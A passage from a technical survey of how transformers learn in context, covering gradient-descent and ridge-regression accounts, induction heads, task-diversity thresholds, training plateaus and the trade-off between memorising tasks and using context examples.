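In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed that transformers can also implement ridge regression. Ridge regression involves inverting a matrix, which is awkward for a network, but a standard formula updates the inverse one example at a time using only multiplication and division. They proved that a fixed number of layers can perform one such update with a width that grows with $d^2$, whereas one gradient step needs a width that grows only with $d$.

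They then trained transformers on problems with eight coefficients. Without noise, a 16-layer network closely matched least squares. With noise, the ridge penalty that best matched the network's predictions was always the Bayes-optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

One-layer networks behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more behaved most like least squares. Least squares was ideal because these problems had no noise, and the shallower networks apparently had too few layers to match it.

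To look for intermediate steps, Akyürek and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict quantities from a transformer's activations. In a problem with four coefficients, the probes could recover $X^\top y$ around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. In the two-point example, $X^\top y$ would be 10 and the least-squares coefficient would be 2. The probes did much worse on a control network trained with the same coefficients in every episode, which did not have to learn them from the context.

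Both gradient descent and ridge regression use $X^\top y$, so finding it in the activations doesn't show which of them the network runs. A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use a quantity, only that the activations contain it.

Matching predictions can also be ambiguous, as the two-point example shows. In the last column of this table, the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule $y = 2x$. The query is 3 in both cases.

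| Method | Prediction from (1, 2), (2, 4) | Prediction from (2, 4), (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, size 0.1 | 3 | 12 |
| One gradient step, size 4/21 | 5.71 | 22.86 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 0.25 | 5.71 | 5.93 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |

On the first pair of examples, a gradient step of size 4/21 gives exactly the same answer as ridge regression, but on the second pair the answers differ. Tests on unfamiliar inputs are therefore much more informative than a close match on typical ones. Even those tests can't distinguish procedures that always give the same answer, such as inverting a matrix directly and running an iterative method until it converges.

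### Softmax attention and learned algorithms

Most of the exact results concern linear attention, but ordinary transformers use softmax attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained single softmax layers on problems with five coefficients and 40 noisy examples. With one attention head, the layer predicted a constant multiple of a weighted average of the context outputs, giving more weight to outputs whose inputs were similar to the query. With two heads, it learned something much closer to gradient descent.

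The two heads had opposite signs. Writing $s_i = x_i \cdot x_q$ for the similarity of example $i$ to the query, their combined prediction was

$$\mu \sum_i y_i \big[\text{softmax}(\omega s)_i - \text{softmax}(-\omega s)_i\big].$$

For small $\omega$ and $L$ examples, each softmax weight is approximately $\frac{1}{L}(1 \pm \omega (s_i - \bar s))$, where $\bar s$ is the average similarity. The constant parts cancel, leaving

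$$\frac{2\mu\omega}{L} \sum_i y_i\,(s_i - \bar s).$$

This is a gradient step with the average input subtracted. Training settled on $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, so the step size $2\mu\omega$ was about 0.9. Layers with more heads learned almost the same predictor. Their error stayed within a constant factor of the Bayes-optimal error but didn't reach it, as expected from a single step.

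Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) show in *Softmax > Linear* that, for classification, one softmax attention layer can perform a gradient step in a richer space of features, where similarity falls with distance. The step is smaller when many examples in the context lie close to the query. Trained layers behaved much like this construction, and softmax attention outperformed linear attention on the harder versions of the task.

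With inputs of length 1, though, the softmax layer computes

$$c \sum_i y_i \; \text{softmax}(\beta\, x_i \cdot x_q)_i,$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ are constants, and then turns the result into class probabilities. Apart from the constants and that last step, this is the similarity-weighted vote that matching networks use. "One gradient step" and "a vote among similar examples" are two descriptions of the same calculation here, so no experiment could decide between them.

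A network may also learn a procedure that has no established name. Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, built three kinds of classification task, each with a different known best method, including matching networks for one and prototypical networks for another. A transformer trained on one kind of task drew almost the same boundaries between classes as the best method for that kind.

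When Wu and colleagues trained the transformer on all three kinds of task together, it came close to the best on each, while none of the standard methods did well on every kind. The transformer could also solve a fourth kind of task, in which the class depended on distance from the origin and none of the three methods was suitable. This suggests that it was not simply selecting one of three stored methods. Wu and colleagues conclude that it had learned a new algorithm fitted to its training distribution, and that its performance was sensitive to changes in that distribution.

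### The dispute over language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object to extending the gradient-descent account to language models in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The regression networks were trained only on sequences of solved examples from one family of tasks, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. Showing that a transformer can run gradient descent, or learns to do so under special training, doesn't show that a language model does it.

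Shen and colleagues also object to the constructed weights. More than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices need to match, and many dense matrices have the same product. Shen and colleagues also ask how a network could obtain the number of examples, which the construction divides by. Softmax attention does this division automatically, since its weights always add up to 1.

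Shen and colleagues' behavioural evidence is stronger. A gradient step on a batch of examples doesn't depend on their order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed considerably when the same eight examples were reordered in the prompt. They changed more than they did when the researchers trained the model with variants of gradient descent that do depend on order. This sensitivity to order is also evidence against any other method that ignores order, including exact ridge regression.

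Shen and colleagues then compared placing a few examples in LLaMA-7B's context with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between these two methods than between two orderings of the context. They tried updating the whole model and updating a single value matrix, but couldn't test every possible part of the model. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that learning in context is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but weaker evidence about whether some layers take gradient-like steps on a much smaller model held in the activations.

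### Induction heads

Work on language models has produced a different candidate, the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Suppose a model has read the symbols X, Y, Z, X and must predict the next one:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
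|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | X | Y | Z | X |
| Preceding symbol, copied by the first head | none | X | Y | Z |
| Does the copy match the current symbol, X? | no | yes | no | no |

1. In one layer, a head at each position copies in the preceding symbol. Position 2 now contains both Y and the information that X came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 searches for a position whose preceding symbol was X, and finds position 2.
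3. The head reads Y from position 2 and raises the probability that Y comes next.

The same steps work for any symbols, including pairs that never appeared together in training. The steps normally require two layers, because the second head's search depends on what the first head copied.

Induction heads are closely linked to the gradient-step construction, which assumes that each item already holds an input with its output. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied inputs and outputs as separate items, a two-layer network did as well as one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer had become sensitive to the neighbouring item, which suggests that it was joining each input to its output. If every symbol is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, then $x_i \cdot x_q$ is 1 when the context input $x_i$ and the query $x_q$ are the same symbol, and 0 otherwise. The gradient-step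 formula then returns whatever followed that symbol earlier, as an induction head does.

### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This measure covers any benefit from earlier text, not only learning a task from solved examples. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction heads.

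The change also introduced characteristic mistakes. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Induction heads and the abrupt improvement in in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix information from the current and preceding tokens, which makes the first of the two heads in the copying circuit unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also showed the abrupt improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

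Olsson and colleagues also removed individual attention heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models that also had ordinary neural-network layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but it was harder to show that these heads accounted for most of it. The researchers didn't remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there was mainly correlational.

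*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal experiments to larger models. On artificial token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance when all their induction heads were disabled. A model with 3 billion weights did far worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the models rely on induction heads to learn patterns in such sequences, but learning a new task described in ordinary language may also depend on other mechanisms.

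Induction heads can also form part of more complex procedures. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues gave other networks built-in matching heads that extend the idea to several symbols at once. Adding these heads to a language model with 340 million weights lowered its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, by up to 6.7% on ordinary text. Networks trained on Markov chains develop related circuits that count how often each symbol follows another.

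## How many training tasks are needed, and why training stalls

A network trained on too few tasks can store them in its weights, and it then fails on any others. Training on many more tasks prevents this, but the loss often barely changes for tens of thousands of steps before the network starts to learn from context.

### Memorising, recognising and learning

Kirsch and colleagues distinguish three behaviours in their transformed digit tasks. The images in each task are scrambled by a different random matrix, so even a single image carries some information about which task it comes from. A network that has memorised the tasks can therefore answer correctly from the first image. A network that recognises tasks needs some labelled examples to identify which stored task it has been given. A network that learns can use the examples to solve a task it has not stored.

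All three can reach high accuracy by the end of a training episode. To tell them apart, we need the accuracy at the start of the episode as well, and the accuracy on tasks that weren't in training:

| Behaviour | Seen task, first image | Seen task, last image | Unseen task, first image | Unseen task, last image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | high | high | chance | chance |
| Recognising | chance | high | chance | chance |
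| Learning | chance | high | chance | high |
| Training has stalled | chance | chance | chance | chance |

Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks and measured how much accuracy rose between the first and last predictions. With few tasks, accuracy didn't rise, because the networks had memorised the tasks. With more tasks, it rose only on tasks seen in training. Accuracy didn't rise on new digit tasks or on Fashion MNIST until the networks were trained on at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks.

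The size of the network mattered too. An ordinary classifier, which received one image at a time, could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size, as one would expect if it stored each task separately. But a large enough transformer, trained on enough tasks, could handle a seemingly unlimited number.

Near the transition, the outcome depended on chance. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer from 32 random starting points for each of several task counts. In almost every run, the network either memorized the training tasks or learned a general learning method. At around 6,000 tasks, some networks learned the general method, and with many more tasks, all of them did. The transition was much smoother when the tasks came from Fashion MNIST.

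The general method transferred well to some datasets. A transformer trained only on digit tasks learned Fashion MNIST as well as one trained on Fashion MNIST tasks, though transfer in the other direction was weaker. After 99 examples, the digit-trained network labelled 53.4% of handwritten Japanese characters correctly, compared with 37.9% for ordinary gradient descent. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy was only 14.6%. On CIFAR10, accuracy was only 19.4% with raw pixels but about 45% with features from a separately trained image network.

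### A regression test with known optima

Linear regression has exact formulas for what a perfect recogniser and a perfect learner would predict, which nobody can calculate for images. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with these predictions in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

Each task had eight coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sequence had 16 examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and the network predicted every output from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of $M$ tasks, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, before training. Every training sequence used one of these tasks, with fresh inputs and fresh noise.

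The lowest possible training loss belongs to the Bayesian estimator whose prior contains only those $M$ tasks:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} \exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)} \cdot x_j)^2\big)}.$$

This estimator, called dMMSE, is a weighted average of the known tasks, where a task's weight $p_i$ falls exponentially with its squared error on the examples so far. It is optimal when the examples come from one of the known tasks, because it only has to recognise which one. For new tasks from the same normal distribution, the optimal estimator is ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25.

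Consider again the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, for which ridge regression predicts 5.71 and the correct answer is 6. If the only training tasks were $w = 1$ and $w = 2.5$, their squared errors on the examples would total 5 and 1.25, so dMMSE would give $w = 2.5$ more than 99.9% of the weight and predict 7.5. More examples of the same rule would bring ridge regression's prediction closer to 6, but dMMSE's would stay at 7.5.

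The main model was an eight-layer transformer trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it closely matched dMMSE, so it was excellent on those tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks increased further, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's did.

To find the number of tasks at which the change becomes decisive, Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training brought the network closer to dMMSE, but above that threshold it unexpectedly brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of steps or the number of sequences per step.

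Several other changes moved the threshold:

- **Weight decay:** This technique keeps weights small by shrinking them slightly at each step. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold consistently, but it also made predictions worse.
- **Model size:** A model with half the layers and half the width had a threshold of about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks. Making this small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, while making the main model wider had no effect.
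- **Number of coefficients:** With 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks. It grew about in proportion to the number of coefficients, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities grows exponentially.

The main model's layers contain eight times as many weights as the small model's, by the usual count for this architecture, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. This suggests a limit on storage, but storage can't be the whole explanation, because widening the main model further made no difference.

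### Why success on new tasks costs training loss

dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss, but it does badly on new tasks even when $M$ is large. With 32,768 known tasks, the closest one is, by a rough calculation, about 0.9 away from a typical new task in the eight-dimensional space of coefficients. Using that closest task would add about 0.8 to the squared error, more than three times the noise variance. To do well on new tasks at this level of diversity, a network must predict differently from dMMSE and therefore have a higher training loss.

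One possible reason the network departs from dMMSE is that it stores the training tasks imprecisely, which would spread its prior over the gaps between them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each known task in dMMSE with a small cloud of similar tasks, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified dMMSE.

Another possible reason, too little training, seems unlikely because just above the threshold the network had seen each task in nearly 4,000 sequences. Training the small model for four times as many steps also didn't move its threshold. Its weights also suggest that it found the general solution. Averaging them with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks barely raised the training loss if $M$ was at least about $2^{13}$, but raised it a lot for smaller $M$.

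The networks were also tested with coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian. Networks above the threshold then learned the optimal estimator for that distribution, so ridge regression was not simply their default.

### Four strategies and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the transition to particular circuits. Their tasks were Markov chains, which generate random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and its own random table of these probabilities. Every training sequence came from one of a fixed set of chains.

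A network can exploit two kinds of statistics here. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, the two symbols are about equally common, so overall frequencies say little about what comes next. The transitions are more informative, because B has followed A every time. A network can also either predict directly from the statistics or use them to recognise a known chain, whose transition probabilities it then retrieves from its weights. This gives four strategies, all of which appeared in a transformer with two layers:

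| Strategy | Circuit | Works on new chains? |
|---|---|---|
| Count symbols | The first attention layer averages over the sequence. | Yes, but crudely |
| Count transitions | One head finds each preceding symbol, and an induction head finds what followed the current symbol earlier. | Yes, optimally |
| Recognise the chain from symbol counts | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and later layers retrieve the stored chain. | No |
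| Recognise the chain from transitions | The first layer encodes neighbouring pairs, the second attention layer averages them, and a final feed-forward block decodes the average. | No |

In the last circuit, the average acts as a compact label for the chain. When Gibson and colleagues took this average from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A, the network predicted with B's transition probabilities, which shows that later layers use the label.

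All the networks started by counting symbols. With fewer than about 94 chains they went on to recognise chains, and with more they switched abruptly to counting transitions. Gibson and colleagues explain this first threshold as a race between two circuits. The transition-counting circuit takes the same time to form however many chains there are, but storing more chains takes longer. The circuit that is ahead has more influence over the prediction, so it receives larger gradients while the other's shrink. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would be better in the end. In 64 runs with exactly 94 chains, networks either formed the transition-counting circuit early or never formed it.

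They tested this explanation by interfering with each side of the race:

- Slowing the learning of the transition-counting circuit, with the architecture unchanged, roughly doubled the threshold.
- Telling the network which chain it faced, which made storing the chains faster, raised the threshold about tenfold.

Above 94 chains, a network that counts transitions can still switch to recognising chains later in training. The switch took longer with more chains, and the delays followed a curve that becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues take this as a second threshold, above which the network never switches. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, but a separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks eventually stored, gave about 5,000.

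The second threshold seems to depend on how much the network can encode. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, removing one layer from the part that decodes the label cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while changing the depth of the part that encodes pairs barely changed it. The network could distinguish more chains than it could store transition probabilities for.

The threshold in the regression experiments resembles this second one. Below it, the small transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved back towards dMMSE, and weight decay and model size had the effects expected from a storage limit. The split outcomes near 6,000 digit tasks look more like a race, though nobody has traced the circuits in that case.

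### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same competition without referring to circuits. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, one with the training tasks as its prior and one with the full distribution that those tasks came from. After $n$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the log odds in favour of the first predictor, the recogniser, are

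$$\gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - \Delta C(M).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the recogniser's average training loss is, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex the recogniser is. Each predictor's complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data it needs. The recogniser has to include every training task, so its complexity grows with $M$.

Early in training $n$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network favours the simpler general predictor. The loss term grows with further training and can eventually reverse the preference. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch,

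$$n^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C(M)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

As the number of tasks grows, the recogniser becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so $n^*$ grows faster than $M$. Experiments on a symbol-counting task confirmed this. Wider networks also recognised training tasks more easily, as if they penalised complexity less.

The formula has only three fitted constants: $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and an exponent $\beta$ in the complexity term. Fitted to some training conditions, it predicted the networks' outputs in others very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression (1 would be a perfect fit). But compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard something is for a transformer to learn, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge. In the race experiments, slowing down one circuit also doubled the first threshold, even though it didn't change the loss or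 compressed size of either predictor. If the speed of learning has its own effect, loss and complexity can't fully explain the outcome.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute two of the conclusions that Raventós and colleagues drew. The first is that networks that match ridge regression are "non-Bayesian". Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the distribution the training tasks were drawn from, and a learner that prefers simple solutions can rationally choose it. The second is that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general predictor. In the symbol-counting task, networks drifted slowly towards recognition even with many tasks. Both observations may be correct, since symbol counting is a different task from regression.

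Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing for that same symbol-counting task from the amount of data, with no fitted constants. Each of $M$ topics has its own fixed probabilities for $V$ symbols, so describing all the topics takes about $MV$ numbers. An ideal learner trained on $n$ sequences of $T$ symbols has an average loss above the perfect recogniser's of about

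$$\frac{MV}{2nT}.$$

The learner therefore needs many more training symbols than there are numbers to estimate. With 512 topics and 32 symbols, for example, it must estimate 16,384 numbers. The general rule, as for coins of every bias, is to add one to each count, now for $V$ symbols. The data needed to learn this rule depend on $V$ but not on the number of topics, so with enough topics the learner always learns the general rule first. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

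Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a learner with enough data eventually stops using the general rule, unless something limits its parameters or its training. The second threshold that Gibson and colleagues found could be such a limit. The regression experiments also suggest one. With $2^{15}$ tasks, the network had about 262,000 coefficients to store and had trained on about two billion examples, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain why it failed to match dMMSE.

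### Number of tasks and kinds of task

All these experiments vary the number of tasks within one family. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that "task diversity" can also mean the number of different families. A million linear functions are many tasks, but they all belong to one family.

How many tasks a family requires depends on how much its members have in common. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, prove an upper bound on a transformer's error with two parts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error after training on $\Gamma$ tasks with $\ell$ context examples each is at most of the order of the larger of

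$$\ell^{-1/3} \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\frac{\ell^2}{\Gamma}\right)^{2/(q+2)},$$

where $q$ grows with the intrinsic dimension of the task family, roughly the number of independent ways in which its tasks can differ, and with the dimension of the inputs. To halve the second part, we need 32 times as many tasks if $q$ is 8, and 1,024 times as many if $q$ is 18. The first part doesn't depend on $q$, so once training has covered a complicated family well enough, the bound doesn't require longer contexts for it.

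Shi and colleagues illustrate this with quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on all such functions and another on a hidden two-dimensional subfamily, then tested both on the subfamily. With four context examples, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 0.08. Ridge regression on all 21 coefficients had an error of 0.68 with four examples and 0.17 even with sixteen. The second transformer had learned the subfamily's shared structure in training, so it needed the context only to identify which function in the subfamily had produced the examples.

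### The training plateau

When Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on $2^{16}$ tasks made from Fashion MNIST, the loss hardly fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network learned small accidental regularities in the training tasks, and its loss on unseen tasks rose slightly.

A plateau can look like a failure to learn. Kirsch and colleagues stopped their runs at 50,000 steps, when some were still on the plateau. Training on more tasks lengthened the plateau, possibly because it made early memorising harder. The number of tasks can therefore be too small for general learning or too large for the available training time.

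In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found that during a plateau in regression experiments, the network makes the best prediction possible without learning the current function. For instance, if the coefficients average $\mu$ across tasks, it predicts $\mu \cdot x$ whatever the examples are. When training mixes several families of functions, the network uses the context to identify the family but not the particular function.

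Other work also finds partial solutions at this stage. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that, when the next symbol depends on several preceding ones, solutions that use fewer of them lie at points where the loss is nearly flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) identify slow learning of attention as a main bottleneck and report that directly changing the attention considerably altered the length of the plateau.

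The Markov-chain experiments show in more detail why the loss can stay flat and then drop. The transition-counting circuit relies on two heads: the one that finds the preceding symbol, with strength $\delta$, and the induction head, with strength $\beta$. Each is almost useless without the other. Near the start, when both are close to zero, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_0 - c_\beta\, \beta - c_\delta\, \delta,$$

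where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss from counting symbols. The constants $c_\beta$ and $c_\delta$ are positive but tiny, and they shrink as sequences get longer. One source of $c_\delta$ is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier, which gives the first head a small advantage on its own. Both strengths grow slowly until they are large enough to reinforce each other, and then the loss falls steeply.

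Gibson and colleagues checked this by changing one symbol near the end of each sequence, which removed the small advantage. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, so its early growth was much slower.

### Ways to shorten the plateau

Kirsch and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Larger batches:** Averaging the gradient over more tasks at each step reduces its noise, and the plateau then takes fewer steps. But the network processes more tasks in total before leaving it, so this saves time only if the hardware can process them in parallel.
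- **A different optimiser setting:** Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$, so that weights with small gradients still move. On the plateau, most gradients were so small that $\epsilon$ dominated the sum. If a gradient is a tenth of $\epsilon$, for example, the step is only about a tenth of its intended size. A smaller $\epsilon$ more than halved the plateau, and using only the sign of the averaged gradient had a similar effect.
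- **Biased labels:** Using the same assignment of labels for part of every batch removed the plateau completely. The network first memorised this easy part and then went on to learn in general, even when most of the batch used the fixed labels. Kirsch and colleagues don't know exactly why this works.

Adding other families of tasks can help even more. Kim and colleagues trained transformers on up to six families at once and kept the total number of sequences per step the same. In the parity family, the answer is the product of two hidden inputs, each either 1 or −1. The table gives the average number of steps before the network left the plateau:

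| Families trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

With six families, the network left the linear-regression plateau about 19 times sooner, although only a sixth of the sequences were linear regression. Kirsch and colleagues found that more tasks lengthen the plateau, but they added tasks of the same kind, so the two results are consistent.

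Kim and colleagues suggest that the families share some structure, that learning this structure causes the plateau, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier to learn. Their evidence is that a network that had just left the plateau on one family learned another much faster than a new network did. Kwon and colleagues prove a version of this idea for linear attention. Suppose that one family of tasks varies along directions 1 and 2, and another along directions 2 and 3. Direction 2 accounts for half of the total variation in the mixture, but would account for only a third if every task varied equally along all three directions with the same total variation. The network therefore learns the shared direction sooner when trained on the mixture, and then learns the others quickly.

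However, adding these families didn't shorten the plateau for learning artificial languages generated by random machines, although adding the languages did shorten the other families' plateaus. It is also unclear what structure the families share. Kim and colleagues tested one obvious candidate, induction heads, by first training networks on a retrieval task that induction heads solve, but the later plateaus were not much shorter.

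## When the network stores answers in its weights

A network that recognises stored tasks still needs some context examples, unless the query alone reveals the task, as it does in some task distributions. In those distributions, gradient descent can reach a low training loss without producing a network that learns from context.

### Queries that give away the task

In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this failure on a problem where each task is one object. Each context example pairs a grey-scale picture of the object, turned at random on a table, with the object's angle from a reference position. Each object has its own arbitrary reference position, so nobody can tell the angle of an unfamiliar object without solved examples.

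Yin and colleagues used 50 objects for training and 15 others for testing. A network can store the 50 reference positions in its weights, recognise the object in the query picture and ignore the context. It will do well even on new pictures of those 50 objects, but it will fail on the other 15.

Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function from query to answer solves them all. Line-fitting tasks are mutually exclusive because the same input needs different outputs on different lines, and so are image episodes with shuffled labels. The pose tasks are not mutually exclusive, because each object looks different and has only one reference position.

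In the pose problem, a designer could fix this by choosing new reference positions in every episode. Other problems don't allow such changes. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history, with each patient as a task. Randomly reassigning drugs to symptoms would destroy the relationship the system has to learn.

### A penalty on stored information

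For problems like these, Yin and colleagues proposed making it costly to store answers in the weights. They replaced each affected weight with a random draw from a normal distribution, whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ gradient descent adjusts. The training loss then includes $\beta$ times the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one, which for a single weight is

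$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

A weight that is pure noise, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, adds nothing to the penalty. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats. Storing 50 reference positions takes many precise weights, so the penalty is lower when the network reads the position from the context. The penalty applies only to weights that could produce an answer without the context, not to those that process the context examples.

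Yin and colleagues tested the penalty on MAML and on the conditional neural process, a fixed-weight method that compresses the context examples into a summary. The table gives the mean squared error on the 15 new objects:

| Method | No penalty | Weight decay on all weights | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | 8.48 | 6.86 | 2.89 |
| MAML | 5.39 | not reported | 2.26 |

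Applying a similar noise-based penalty to every weight of the neural process gave an error of 7.73, so the choice of which weights to penalize matters a great deal.

The penalty also helped MAML on image classification with fixed labels. With 20 Omniglot characters and one example of each, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. On photographs, with five classes and one example of each, it rose from 26.3% to 43.6%, but a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 41.1%.

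The training loss does not reveal this failure. In the pose problem, runs in which the network memorised had a lower training error than runs in which it learned to use the context. The strength $\beta$ therefore has to be tuned on separate validation tasks. If it is too low, the network memorises, and if it is too high, the network can't store enough to do the task.

Yin and colleagues also tried limiting the information that passes from the query through the activations, but this sometimes failed. They suspect the network computed the answer from the query and then passed on only the answer, which takes very little information.

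*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) proposed another regulariser for tasks that aren't mutually exclusive. A lot of later work, including TabPFN and research by Kirsch and colleagues, instead avoids the problem by generating too many tasks to memorise. A regulariser is still useful when only a small, fixed set of real tasks is available.

### When both routes give the right answer

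A network may never learn to use the context, as in the pose problem, or it may learn to use it and later stop. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies the second case, using image episodes built so that a network can solve them either from the context or from answers stored in its weights.

Each sequence contained eight labelled Omniglot images and a query. Three images came from the query's class, three from one other class, and two from the remaining classes. Every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of a matching image in the sequence (in-context learning) or recall the label from its weights (in-weights learning).

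Since both routes give the same answer in training, telling them apart takes special test sequences. Suppose that classes A, B, C and D always had labels 23, 24, 25 and 26 in training, and that the query is a new picture of A:

| Test | Context, shortened | Answer from matching images | Answer from stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training sequence | A is 23, B is 24 | 23 | 23 |
| New labels | A is 0, B is 1 | 0 | no valid answer |
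| No match | C is 25, D is 26 | no valid answer | 23 |
| Label present, no match | C is 23, D is 26 | no valid answer | 23 |
| Swapped labels | A is 24, B is 23 | 24 | 23 |

The new-label test counts only the outputs 0 and 1, so guessing scores 50%. The swapped-label test is the most direct because the two routes lead to different answers.

### The rise and fall of in-context learning

Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 classes with 20 images each. Over as many as 50 million training steps, its accuracy on the new-label test rose to a peak and then fell. The training loss kept falling throughout, so again it did not reveal the change. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, which made in-context learning look permanent.

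Several changes affected the timing, but few prevented the decline:

- **Depth** had no consistent effect, and an 18-layer network peaked lower than a 12-layer one.
- **Width** raised the peak and slowed the decline.
- **More classes** had the same effect as more width, probably because each class then appeared less often.
- **Uneven class frequencies** delayed the peak if the skew was moderate. With an extreme skew, in-context learning never appeared.

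Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) from LLaMA models. In-context learning again faded in every case where it had appeared.

They suggest this happens because attention never matches images perfectly. A softmax always gives some weight to the wrong examples, so copying leaves a small loss even when the most probable answer is correct. Stored labels don't have this limit, so further training favours them.

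### How the two routes share a circuit

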